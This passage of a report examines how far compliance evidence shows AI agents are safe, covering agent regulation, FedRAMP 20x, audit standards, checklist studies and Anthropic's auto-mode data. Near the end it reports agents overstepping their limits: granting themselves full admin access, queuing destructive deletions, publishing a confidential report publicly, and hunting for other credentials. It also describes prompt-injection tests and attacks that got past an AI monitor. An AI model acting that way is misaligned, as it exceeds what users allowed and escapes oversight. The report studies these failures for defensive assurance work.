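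The conclusion is a legal interpretation by specialists, and no court or regulator is known to have adopted it. Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents or on changes in their behaviour during use. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This advice holds whether or not a court would fully accept their interpretation, because a provider needs the inventory to know what its log and checks should cover.

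### American laws for frontier developers

The main American state laws on AI safety cover only large frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable models. A bank that uses an AI loan assistant has no duties under these laws, though it must still obey ordinary lending and privacy laws.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but they have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

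Under both laws, the developer writes the framework. Once published, it gives outsiders a fixed policy against which to judge the company's conduct. But a developer can make compliance easier by promising less, and outsiders rarely see the records that would show whether it kept its promises.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties, but it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until then, none of the three states requires an outside auditor.

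The White House has obtained an earlier but voluntary commitment. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An audit opinion issued before those standards would depend on criteria that the auditor and the company had chosen themselves. Auditors could largely avoid this problem by waiting for the standards.

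### The British regulator's position

British data protection law applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, so it covers ordinary users of agents. In October 2026, the UK's data regulator, the ICO, warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data when they use AI systems, even if those systems act autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reported in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

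A log can therefore help a company find out why its agent emailed an applicant's file to a stranger, but the company remains responsible even if an entry shows that the agent chose to send it. The company also remains responsible if a vendor's software marked the relevant control as "satisfied", although it may have a claim against the vendor under their contract.

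## How regulators and auditors test evidence produced by machines

The US government already accepts software-generated evidence when it approves cloud services for its agencies, and it has published instructions for testing that evidence. In 2025 its approval programme, FedRAMP, introduced a route called 20x that relies heavily on automated checks of a provider's security. 20x does not cover the conduct of AI agents, but an assessor could follow the same instructions to test a company's claim about an agent.

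### Key Security Indicators and the pilots

Under FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, providers document each security control individually. Attempts to automate this mostly produced the same documents faster, for instance in the OSCAL format. FedRAMP decided this wasn't enough, because the law behind the programme calls for automating the assessments and reviews themselves.

The 20x route uses Key Security Indicators instead. FedRAMP defines an indicator as an "outcome claim", and the provider decides how to measure the outcome. For example, a provider might claim that every employee with access to customer data logs in with a second factor, and run a program each night that looks for accounts without one. Letting providers choose the measurement suits services with very different designs, but a customer can't assume that two providers that pass the same indicator ran equally demanding tests.

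FedRAMP ran two pilots before opening the route to everyone. The first tested the indicators as a proof of concept. The second lasted from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and applied them at the Moderate level, which is for systems where a security failure would do serious harm. It drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP authorised a first group, limited to three providers, on 6 March and had authorised six more by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026).

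FedRAMP's recap of the pilot credits the new approach with freeing security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". It lists what made reviews faster, including clear failure criteria and assessors who read the code behind the checks. It doesn't report how many faulty checks the assessors found, which would be more useful for judging how far to trust automated evidence.

FedRAMP finalised the rules on 25 June 2026 and announced them in *Propelling Change* (2026). They took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), and become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. Applications opened on 3 August for Class A, the pilot level, and on 31 August for Classes B and C, which FedRAMP equates with the old Low and Moderate levels. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June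 2027. It plans to retire existing Rev5 authorisations by the end of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. The open route is a few months old, so it is too early to know how well its certifications predict good security.

### Seven questions about a payment claim

FedRAMP tells assessors to trace important checks from end to end and gives them seven questions for doing so. Suppose a company's agent pays its suppliers, and the company claims that a manager approved every October payment above $10,000 before the agent sent it. The company's dashboard shows 100% compliance, but each of the seven questions could uncover a different fault.

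| What the assessor has to find out | A fault it could uncover in the payment claim |
|---|---|
| Which resources and data are in scope? | The dashboard covers bank transfers, but the agent can also pay by company card |
| Where does the source data come from? | The list of payments comes from the agent's own log, not from the bank |
| How does the provider collect and transform it? | The import treats euros as dollars, so some payments above the limit appear to be below it |
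| What code, queries, thresholds or human decisions produce the result? | The query skips payments that have no approval record |
| What counts as failure? | Nobody has decided whether an approval ten minutes after the payment is a failure |
| How does the provider detect and respond to a failed check? | The alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, and the agent can still make payments |
| Does the final report keep the result and its context? | The report has the word "satisfied" but leaves out the period and the missing card payments |

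The fault in the query is easy to introduce by accident. Suppose the agent made 84 bank transfers above the limit, and three of them had no approval. An engineer writes a query that matches each payment to its approval, then calculates what share of the matched payments had approval in time. The three unapproved payments match nothing, so they disappear from the calculation:

81 / 81 = 100%

The correct figure is

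81 / 84 = 96.4%

A query that checks only whether the approvals on file came in time will return 100% if they all did, even if other payments had no approval. An assessor can't see this from the dashboard alone. FedRAMP warns that a green status can hide missing accounts, faulty integrations or a manual step that never happened, and says the assessor may need to review code. During the second pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* made providers responsible for having the underlying code, data pipelines and configurations assessed.

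The assessor could also find the fault without reading the query. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* told assessors to find out whether an automated check fails when it should, and whether anyone had tested this. The assessor could enter an unapproved payment of $10,001 in a copy of the payment system. The check doesn't work if the dashboard still shows 100%.

FedRAMP also points out that a failed indicator can mean the check is working and has found a real weakness. After the engineer corrects the query, the dashboard drops from 100% to 96.4%, which looks worse but is accurate. Customers who accept only suppliers with perfect scores therefore give those suppliers a reason to leave a faulty query uncorrected.

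The instructions state that "automation is not proof by itself", and that evidence from opaque tools or unreviewed code deserves scrutiny. If a company buys compliance software whose vendor keeps its rules secret, the company's assessor would need either to have the vendor explain how the software reaches each result or to test the software with known violations.

### Separate records and the depth of testing

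FedRAMP encourages providers and assessors to talk early and often, and lets them work in the same platform. The assessor's comments can appear beside the provider's results, but the provider and assessor must keep separate records, and the provider should not edit the substance of the findings. An assessor may suggest a clearer check or a stronger security practice, but should not design the provider's solution and then certify it. These rules would not allow the vendor-written test results that DeepDelver alleges in the Delve case.

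In the second, looser pilot, FedRAMP let assessors examine providers they had advised in the previous two years, and let them use their own tools if they documented how they stayed impartial. These allowances were understandable while few people knew the method, but they make the pilot a poor test of how independent assessors perform.

FedRAMP, not the assessor, decides whether a service gets certified, and each agency then judges whether the service suits its own use. The provider alone is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of what it submits, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 20x Assessment*. The company would still be responsible for the 100% figure even if the assessor missed the faulty query.

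Assessors in the second pilot liked the collaboration but complained that they didn't know how deeply or broadly they had to test. For the payment claim, one assessor might watch a demonstration, another might read the query, and a third might trace all 84 transfers to the bank, yet all three could write "tested" in their reports. FedRAMP acknowledged that assessors needed more guidance. The seven questions list what to examine, but they don't specify how many payments or accounts are enough. For now, a reader has to look at what the assessor did, and FedRAMP asks assessors to explain what they tested, how they tested it, and what remains uncertain.

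### A company's own data in a financial audit

Financial auditors have dealt with similar problems for much longer, because most of what they examine comes from the company under audit. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses information that the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

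Accuracy and completeness need different tests, so the auditor has to compare the agent's log with the bank statement in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did with harness records and their ledger. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the British version of the international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, illustrates why with unpaid bills. Testing the recorded bills can show that a company has overstated its debts, but to find understated debts the auditor needs other material, such as suppliers' statements or later payments.

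AS 1105 ranks evidence by its source. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Original documents are more reliable than copies. Internal information is more reliable when the company's controls over it are effective. ISA 500 gives a similar ranking but notes important exceptions, such as when an outside source knows little about the matter.

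Under either standard, more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality, so many more log entries from a harness that drops payments would add little. Neither standard discourages automation, though. AS 1105 lists automated testing as one situation where an auditor might examine every item instead of a sample, so an auditor could run a corrected version of the approval query on all 84 transfers.

If two sources conflict, the auditor has to find out why. Suppose the bank lists 84 transfers and the agent's log lists 83. Under AS 1105, the auditor can't just accept the bank's figure, because the missing entry may be a sign that other entries are unreliable too.

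### Outside data that passes through the company

A bank statement comes from outside the company, but the auditor often gets it from the company, which could have altered the file. The PCAOB added paragraph .10A to address this, and it applies to audits of financial years that start on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must understand where the electronic information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent unwanted changes.

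Audit firms, like the FedRAMP assessors, wanted to know how much testing was enough. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents them, wrote in July 2025 that its conversations with PCAOB staff had not settled the matter and asked for published guidance or an amendment. The PCAOB replied in September with a *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Under the statement, an auditor can skip the separate testing if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone changed the information in a way that makes it unreliable. The auditor judges this from the risks, the importance of the information and the results of other audit work.

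This is a sensible way to save work on a low-risk file, but it relies heavily on the auditor's judgement. For example, if an agent can write to the folder where the company stores its bank statements, an auditor would have trouble calling the chance of a change remote. Getting the statement directly from the bank would avoid the problem.

### Assurance on claims outside the accounts

An accountant who gave an opinion on the October payment claim alone would probably work under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, which covers assurance on matters other than past financial information. Several of its rules fit agents well. Written statements from management are necessary but can't replace other evidence that the accountant could reasonably expect to obtain. The accountant must consider evidence both for and against the claim. Describing the criteria as "substantial compliance" with some set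 of requirements is too imprecise, because it may mislead readers.

An accountant who can't obtain enough good evidence can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the work where the law allows it. These options are the accounting profession's counterpart to the "undecidable" verdict that Zhao and colleagues propose.

An opinion on a process also normally covers only the period the accountant examined. A clean report on October gives no assurance about November, when the agent may be running on a different model or prompt.

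In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISA 500 and ISAE 3000, proposed stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable, and a new definition of audit evidence that takes account of digital information (IAASB, 2026). It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the new text is unlikely to specify how to test an agent's log. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the IAASB aims to issue final standards in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). Until those take effect, auditors have to apply the existing standards to agents.

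### What an audit trail must show under Rule 17a-4

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 used to require American securities brokers to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC has since relaxed this rule. Brokers can now choose between WORM and a system with an audit trail, which lets many of them use their ordinary business systems, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (Federal Register, 2022).

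An audit trail keeps the history of each record. Forvis Mazars' *Know Your Obligations for Preserving and Providing Records* (2022) lists what it has to include:

- every change to a record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes the record
- the individual who took that action
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original and any later versions

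FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, explains in *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) that the system must also automatically verify the completeness and accuracy of its storage process.

Suppose an agent's log records a payment of $12,000, and an employee later changes the amount to $9,800 to bring it under the approval limit. A WORM system would prevent the change. A system with an audit trail would allow it but keep the old amount, the time and the employee's name, so an auditor could see what happened. As with a hash chain, neither would help if the harness had written $9,800 in the first place.

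The requirement to identify an individual is hard to apply when an agent edits records. If several employees use the same agent and it works under one account, the audit trail will show the account but not who asked for the change. A broker could give each agent its own account and record who it was acting for each time. That would also help an auditor tell whether an employee requested an action or the agent chose it on its own.

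### When a compliance statement is false

A company that sells to the US government and misstates its compliance can be sued under the False Claims Act, which imposes liability for knowingly submitting false claims for payment. The Act defines "knowingly" to include reckless disregard for the truth. A contractor that relied on a faulty dashboard in good faith may therefore have a defence, but it may lose that defence if it ignored clear signs of a fault.

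*LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 for compliance with NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information. Government assessors later gave it -170 on a scale that runs from -203 to 110. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations about two Navy contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. The settlement does not establish that the company was liable.

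The Department of Justice then announced a larger settlement on 1 September, under which Honeywell Aerospace would pay about $2.04 million over a defence contract, as Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* reports. The allegations concerned one of the company's networks between April 2020 and December 2023. The Department of Justice's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026) puts restitution at $972,628, so the company is paying 2.1 times that amount. Rachel Tenney, a former employee who brought the original lawsuit, will receive $375,823, about 18% of the settlement, according to GRC Report.

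The Department of Justice takes the view that the government doesn't need to show that anyone broke into a contractor's systems, because the government paid for security it didn't get. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the department bases these cases on the contract, and the department's announcement about LOGZONE mentions no breach. Judges have had few chances to test this view because the department rarely litigates such cases. It reached seven cybersecurity settlements in 2025.

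These cases show that a false attestation can be expensive even if no attack follows. They also show how much enforcement depends on people with inside access, since government assessors exposed the gap at LOGZONE and a former employee brought the Honeywell case. A contractor whose dashboard omits unapproved payments might never face a claim if nobody examines the query behind it. The Act covers only claims on government money, so a private customer who relied on the same false statement would have to sue for breach of contract or fraud.

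### What the regimes share and where they differ

FedRAMP and the audit standards both call for someone outside the company to trace a result back to its source, and neither treats a result as reliable just because software produced it. Both leave the depth of testing largely to professional judgement, which explains why assessors and audit firms made similar complaints. Rule 17a-4 is more specific, but it governs only how a broker preserves a record. The False Claims Act mostly works afterwards, by penalising false statements. The EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves before release.

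The regimes also differ in how they treat small errors. A financial auditor looks for material errors, meaning those large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who read the accounts. Suppose the three unapproved payments were $10,500 each, $31,500 in total, and went to genuine suppliers for goods the company had received. In a company with annual sales of $500 million, they would probably not affect the auditor's opinion on the accounts, but they would still disprove the claim that a manager approved every payment above $10,000.

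A customer therefore can't rely on a clean financial audit for assurance about that claim. A FedRAMP certification wouldn't settle it either, because FedRAMP assesses the security of the cloud service, not each payment a customer's agent makes through it. The customer would have to ask for a separate examination of the payment claim, starting with the bank's records.

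## Whether a true attestation shows that an agent is safe

Suppose the customer gets that separate examination for November, after the company has repaired its approval step, and it finds no problems. The agent made 80 transfers above $10,000, every transfer in the agent's log appears in the bank's records and vice versa, and a manager approved each one before it went out. The attestation is true and its scope is right. If the law or the contract required only those approvals, the company has also complied. The customer still doesn't know whether the manager would have stopped a fraudulent payment.

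### A control that exists, operates and works

A control exists if the company has set it up, for example by adding an approval step to the payment software. It operates if people or programs carry it out whenever they should, as the 80 approvals show. It works if it prevents enough of the harm it targets. If a manager approves every request after two seconds, the control operates but stops no payments.

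If all 80 invoices were genuine, November's records can't show whether the manager checked them carefully, because a careless manager would have approved them all too. To find out, the company could put ten fake invoices into the queue over a few months and count how many the manager rejects. Ten is a small number, and the fakes have to resemble what a real fraudster would send, but the test would give some evidence of the review's effectiveness, which thousands of ordinary approvals could not.

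Most compliance files contain evidence that controls exist and operate. Traccia's search for missing filters and a SOC 2 Type II report both provide this kind of evidence, but neither normally estimates how many harmful events got past the controls. That number is hard to estimate from records alone, because an undetected fraud looks like an ordinary payment.

### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

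The value of a pass as evidence that an agent is adequate depends on the pass's likelihood ratio, which is the share of adequate agents that pass divided by the share of inadequate agents that pass. An agent is adequate here if it causes serious harm no more often than the reader will accept.

Take 1,000 agents, of which 900 are adequate, and two ways of assessing them. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

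| | Compliance tool | Stricter assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate agents that pass | 891 of 900 (99%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Inadequate agents that pass | 90 of 100 (90%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 |
| Passing agents that are adequate | 891 / 981 = 90.8% | 810 / 830 = 97.6% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any assessment, the odds that an agent is adequate are 9 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio for a pass gives 9.9 to 1 if the pass is from the tool and 40.5 to 1 if it is from the assessor.

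A vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 90% of the agents its tool passes are adequate, but that is almost entirely because 90% of the agents were adequate to begin with. If a reader starts out 50% confident that an agent is adequate, a pass from the tool raises that confidence to only 52%, while a pass from the stricter assessor raises it to 82%. However, the stricter assessor also rejects 90 adequate agents, compared with nine for the tool.

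Ten of the 19 agents that fail the tool's assessment are inadequate, about the same proportion as among the 170 that fail the stricter assessor's. A company should therefore take a failure seriously even if it comes from a lax tool.

Running the tool again on the same log adds nothing, because it will give the same answer. Ten different tools, each with a ratio of 1.1 and independent mistakes, would together raise confidence from 90% to about 96%, which is still less than one pass from the stricter assessor would raise it. But their mistakes wouldn't be independent if they all read the log that the harness wrote.

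To estimate the ratio, a vendor has to run its tool on both sound agents and agents with known faults. CatchBench tests methods for spotting excess privilege this way. If an auditor gives every client the same results, as DeepDelver alleges of Delve's auditors, the ratio is 1 and a pass carries no information.

### Checklists in the record and on video

Some of the best measurements of the gap between a completed record and the work it describes come from hospitals. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical safety checklist. Staff go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room, confirming details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies.

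Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) found that staff at a children's hospital adhered poorly to individual items on a surgical checklist. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, they attributed this to how the hospital had introduced the list. According to a summary in the blog post *Paper* (2012), the team checked only 4 of the 13 items in most cases.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared their video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room with the patients' electronic records, in which a nurse ticks off a 28-item version of the checklist. According to the records, staff completed an average of 89% of the items, or about 25 per operation. On the video, they completed 47%, or about 13.

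Part of the difference may be because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they would have missed a nurse who silently checked the patient's wristband. But saying the items aloud is much of the list's purpose, because it is supposed to make the whole team aware of them. The staff had also agreed to be recorded, which would tend to make them more careful than usual.

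The gap almost disappears when counting stages instead of items. Both the records and the video show that the team carried out the first two stages in every operation. A dashboard with one box per stage would have been accurate for those stages, but a reader could easily have taken it as evidence that staff had gone through the items.

*The antibiotic checklist*, a study of a list for antibiotic treatment, compared 7,881 answers with the care that patients actually received. In 20.7% of the answers, staff had reported an action that they had not performed. The opposite error, an action performed but reported as not done, made up only 3.3%. Counting only the items that staff marked as done, about a third were false:

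1,628 / (3,392 + 1,628) = 32.4%

Flattering errors outnumbered unflattering ones by six to one, which random slips would not explain. But neither study shows that anyone meant to deceive, since a person who ticks a familiar list from habit will make the same kind of error.

### Fewer deaths in eight hospitals, no clear change in Ontario

Incomplete use would matter little if the checklist had no effect on patients. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, tested the 19-item WHO checklist in eight hospitals around the world and found large improvements in patients' outcomes. Ontario then prepared to make hospitals publish how often they used a checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one between 2008 and 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared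 patients' outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after adoption.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario were not statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the near-halving in the first study. If the observed difference of 0.06 percentage points were real, it would amount to about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients.

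One explanation is that many surgical teams didn't really use the list. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, which was never below 98% after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote to accompany the study. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes a passage stating that the list "was not actually used". The Copenhagen videos make this explanation easy to believe, but it remains a guess because nobody observed Ontario's operating rooms systematically. Nearly all the hospitals had run some educational programme, although the province did not require formal team training.

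Evidence from a Dutch hospital seems to support the same explanation. Urbach and colleagues report that staff there completed the whole list in only 39% of operations, and that the odds of death fell by 77% for those patients but did not fall for the others. But a team is more likely to skip the list when it is rushing to save someone who is already dying. The researchers think this selection probably accounts for much of the apparent harm of an incomplete list.

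The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It compared each hospital only with its own earlier results, without a control group, and staff knew researchers were watching. Surgical deaths were already falling over time, and journals are more likely to publish a success than a failure.

The two sides debated this in the BMJ in 2019, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who defend the checklist, object that the Ontario study included many minor procedures, such as eye surgery, in which very few patients die. That is a fair point, since 61% of the patients went home the same day. But it doesn't fully explain the result, because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either.

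Haynes and Gawande give more weight to how hospitals introduced the list. Scotland supported its hospitals carefully, and deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during its safety programme, with no such fall among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training had 22% fewer deaths. David Urbach and Justin Dimick reply that the state as a whole showed no improvement, and that hospitals that can finish a demanding programme differ from the rest. The one published randomised trial they cite covered two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths.

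Haynes and Gawande accept that nobody can fully separate the effect of the checklist from that of the training that accompanies it, and Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using it because it improves teamwork. On either view, a completion rate of 98% is poor evidence of safer surgery, because a hospital could report that rate whether its teams discussed every item or a nurse ticked the boxes alone.

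### Why records drift from practice

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a province publishes checklist completion rates, a hospital can raise its rate by checking patients more carefully or by just ticking more boxes, and ticking boxes takes less work. An engineer whose bonus depends on a green dashboard faces the same choice.

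Compliance evidence can also mislead without deliberate gaming. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability, and argues that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with harmful side effects. Organisations come to arrange their work so that an auditor can inspect it. In the payment example, a manager might once have phoned a supplier whose bank details had changed. The call protected well against fraud but left no record. If the company replaces it with an approval button, it will have better evidence but may be less protected against fraud.

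The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related process in American employment. Civil rights laws banned discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do, so companies set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures to show good faith. Judges gradually came to treat these structures as signs of compliance, sometimes without checking closely whether they reduced discrimination. Something similar could happen with agents, because the EU AI Act leaves most providers to decide which events their logs should contain. If most of them buy the same few compliance products, an authority may start to treat whatever those products record as what the law requires.

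Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, explain the drift without relying on gaming or a vague law. They distinguish safety work, such as inspections and risk assessments, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. The safety of work is extremely hard to measure, so people rely on evidence that safety work was done instead. They also argue that safety work can be necessary even if it prevents no injuries, because an organisation won't be allowed to operate unless it can convince others that it is doing enough.

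The explanation fits *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), which found that safety professionals put much of their effort into administration and into demonstrating safety to others, and often couldn't name an objective for a task. A compliance officer who reviews flagged traces because the platform has a queue for them may be in the same position.

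These accounts explain how records kept by honest people can differ from what those people do. They don't establish how large the difference is or how often it occurs, and there is very little measurement of either for AI agents.

### Approvals given by habit

One exception is the approval prompt in coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

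A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97 of every 100 were safe. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which is better evidence because it suggests that they read plans but approve commands out of habit. The comparison is still imperfect, since people have more reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking its style.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, and once in each session the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with such a command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured, and the command did not run even if they approved it.

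Only 143 of the 1,053 users (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), regardless of session length.

The likelihood ratio makes it possible to put a value on the human approvals. The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 86.4%. Even if they approved every safe command they saw, the ratio would be

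1 / 0.864 = 1.16

which is hardly better than the invented compliance tool. For these testers, a log entry recording that a person approved a command was almost no evidence that the command was safe.

The result could be too pessimistic. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer about to delete a company's database might look more carefully. Anthropic also designed the comparison, and it benefits if customers let its agent work longer without interruption. The fall in refusals during long sessions is harder to dismiss, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

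The approval step often doesn't operate at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A company could truthfully attest that its coding agent "has a human approval control" even if half its engineers had switched most of it off.

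Requiring a grant from a separate server, as policy P-7 did for emails, makes an approval easier to prove but doesn't ensure that the approver reads the request. A person who has already approved 50 requests on a phone that day may give the next one no more thought than Anthropic's testers gave theirs.

### What routine checks catch

Routine checks are still useful because they are good at catching common failures that a tired person misses. Auto mode is an example. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked it. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

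Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and because people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

An automated approval still does not prove that an action is safe. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and that version missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes)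 as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

On 10,000 tool calls by the company's own staff, the earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. If the current version does as well, it passes 99.6% of safe commands. It passed 11% of the dangerous ones in the experiment, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 9. That is far better than the testers' 1.16, although the two pass rates come from different versions and tasks.

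A check that takes little effort can also be worth running even when a pass is weak evidence that an agent is adequate. The hypothetical compliance tool rejected ten of the 100 inadequate agents and only nine adequate ones. Those ten probably had the most obvious faults, and a stricter assessor could then concentrate on the agents that passed.

Records also help later inquiry, even when they turn out to be false. Møller and colleagues could compare the video with the nurse's entries only because the Copenhagen hospital required an entry for every item. The hasty sign-offs at BF Borgers likewise became evidence against the firm, and investigators would have had less evidence if nobody had required sign-offs.

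Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and it adapted several of them into examples of what auto mode is supposed to block. Records can be used this way whether or not anyone passed a check, but staff have to report what went wrong, and they are less likely to do so if a dashboard then shows the incident as a failure.

### Model updates

A result also becomes outdated quickly when the agent changes. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack several agents with hidden instructions, using 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with its automatic review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

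The tests used the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review, which Anthropic notes could change the figures. An attestation that cited the 5.83% would have been accurate about the July version but might have been wrong about the one then on sale.

The absence of any successful attack in 720 attempts is weaker evidence than it may seem, too, because each scenario ran ten times and the attempts contain only 72 separate ideas for an attack. With 95% confidence, the share of similar scenarios that would succeed is below about 4%. The attacks were also tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned to the current model might do better.

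Updates that improve a control on average can make it worse in particular cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a new set of attacks, the updated version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Suppose the bank has 200 test attacks for its loan assistant, and the old filter blocks 180. If an update changes the results in the same proportions, the new filter gains ten and loses about four:

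180 + 10 − 4 = 186

The score on the dashboard rises from 90% to 93%, but the dashboard doesn't show that four attacks that failed last month now succeed. If one of them sends out applicants' bank details, the bank is worse off in the way that matters most. The bank can detect such changes by comparing the results for each attack, as well as the total, after every update.

### Harms that no listed control foresaw

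All these tests check only for harms that somebody has already thought of. An agent with many tools may find another way to finish its task that no rule covers. At Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another agent there met an authentication error and started to search the computer for other credentials. Both agents were trying to do what the user had asked.

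Auto mode stopped the publication because it classifies actions by what they would do, using broad categories such as sending data outside the organisation. A narrower control such as Policy P-7, which covers emails with attachments, could easily have missed it. If the mail gateway refused a message and the document agent put the file on a public web page instead, the agent would not have violated P-7, because it would have sent no attachment. The March report would show no violation even though anyone could open the confidential file.

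Harm can also build up from actions that are each within the rules. The payment agent needs approval only for payments above $10,000. If a fraudulent supplier sent 30 invoices for $9,900 each, the agent could pay $297,000 without approval, and the attestation about larger payments would still be true.

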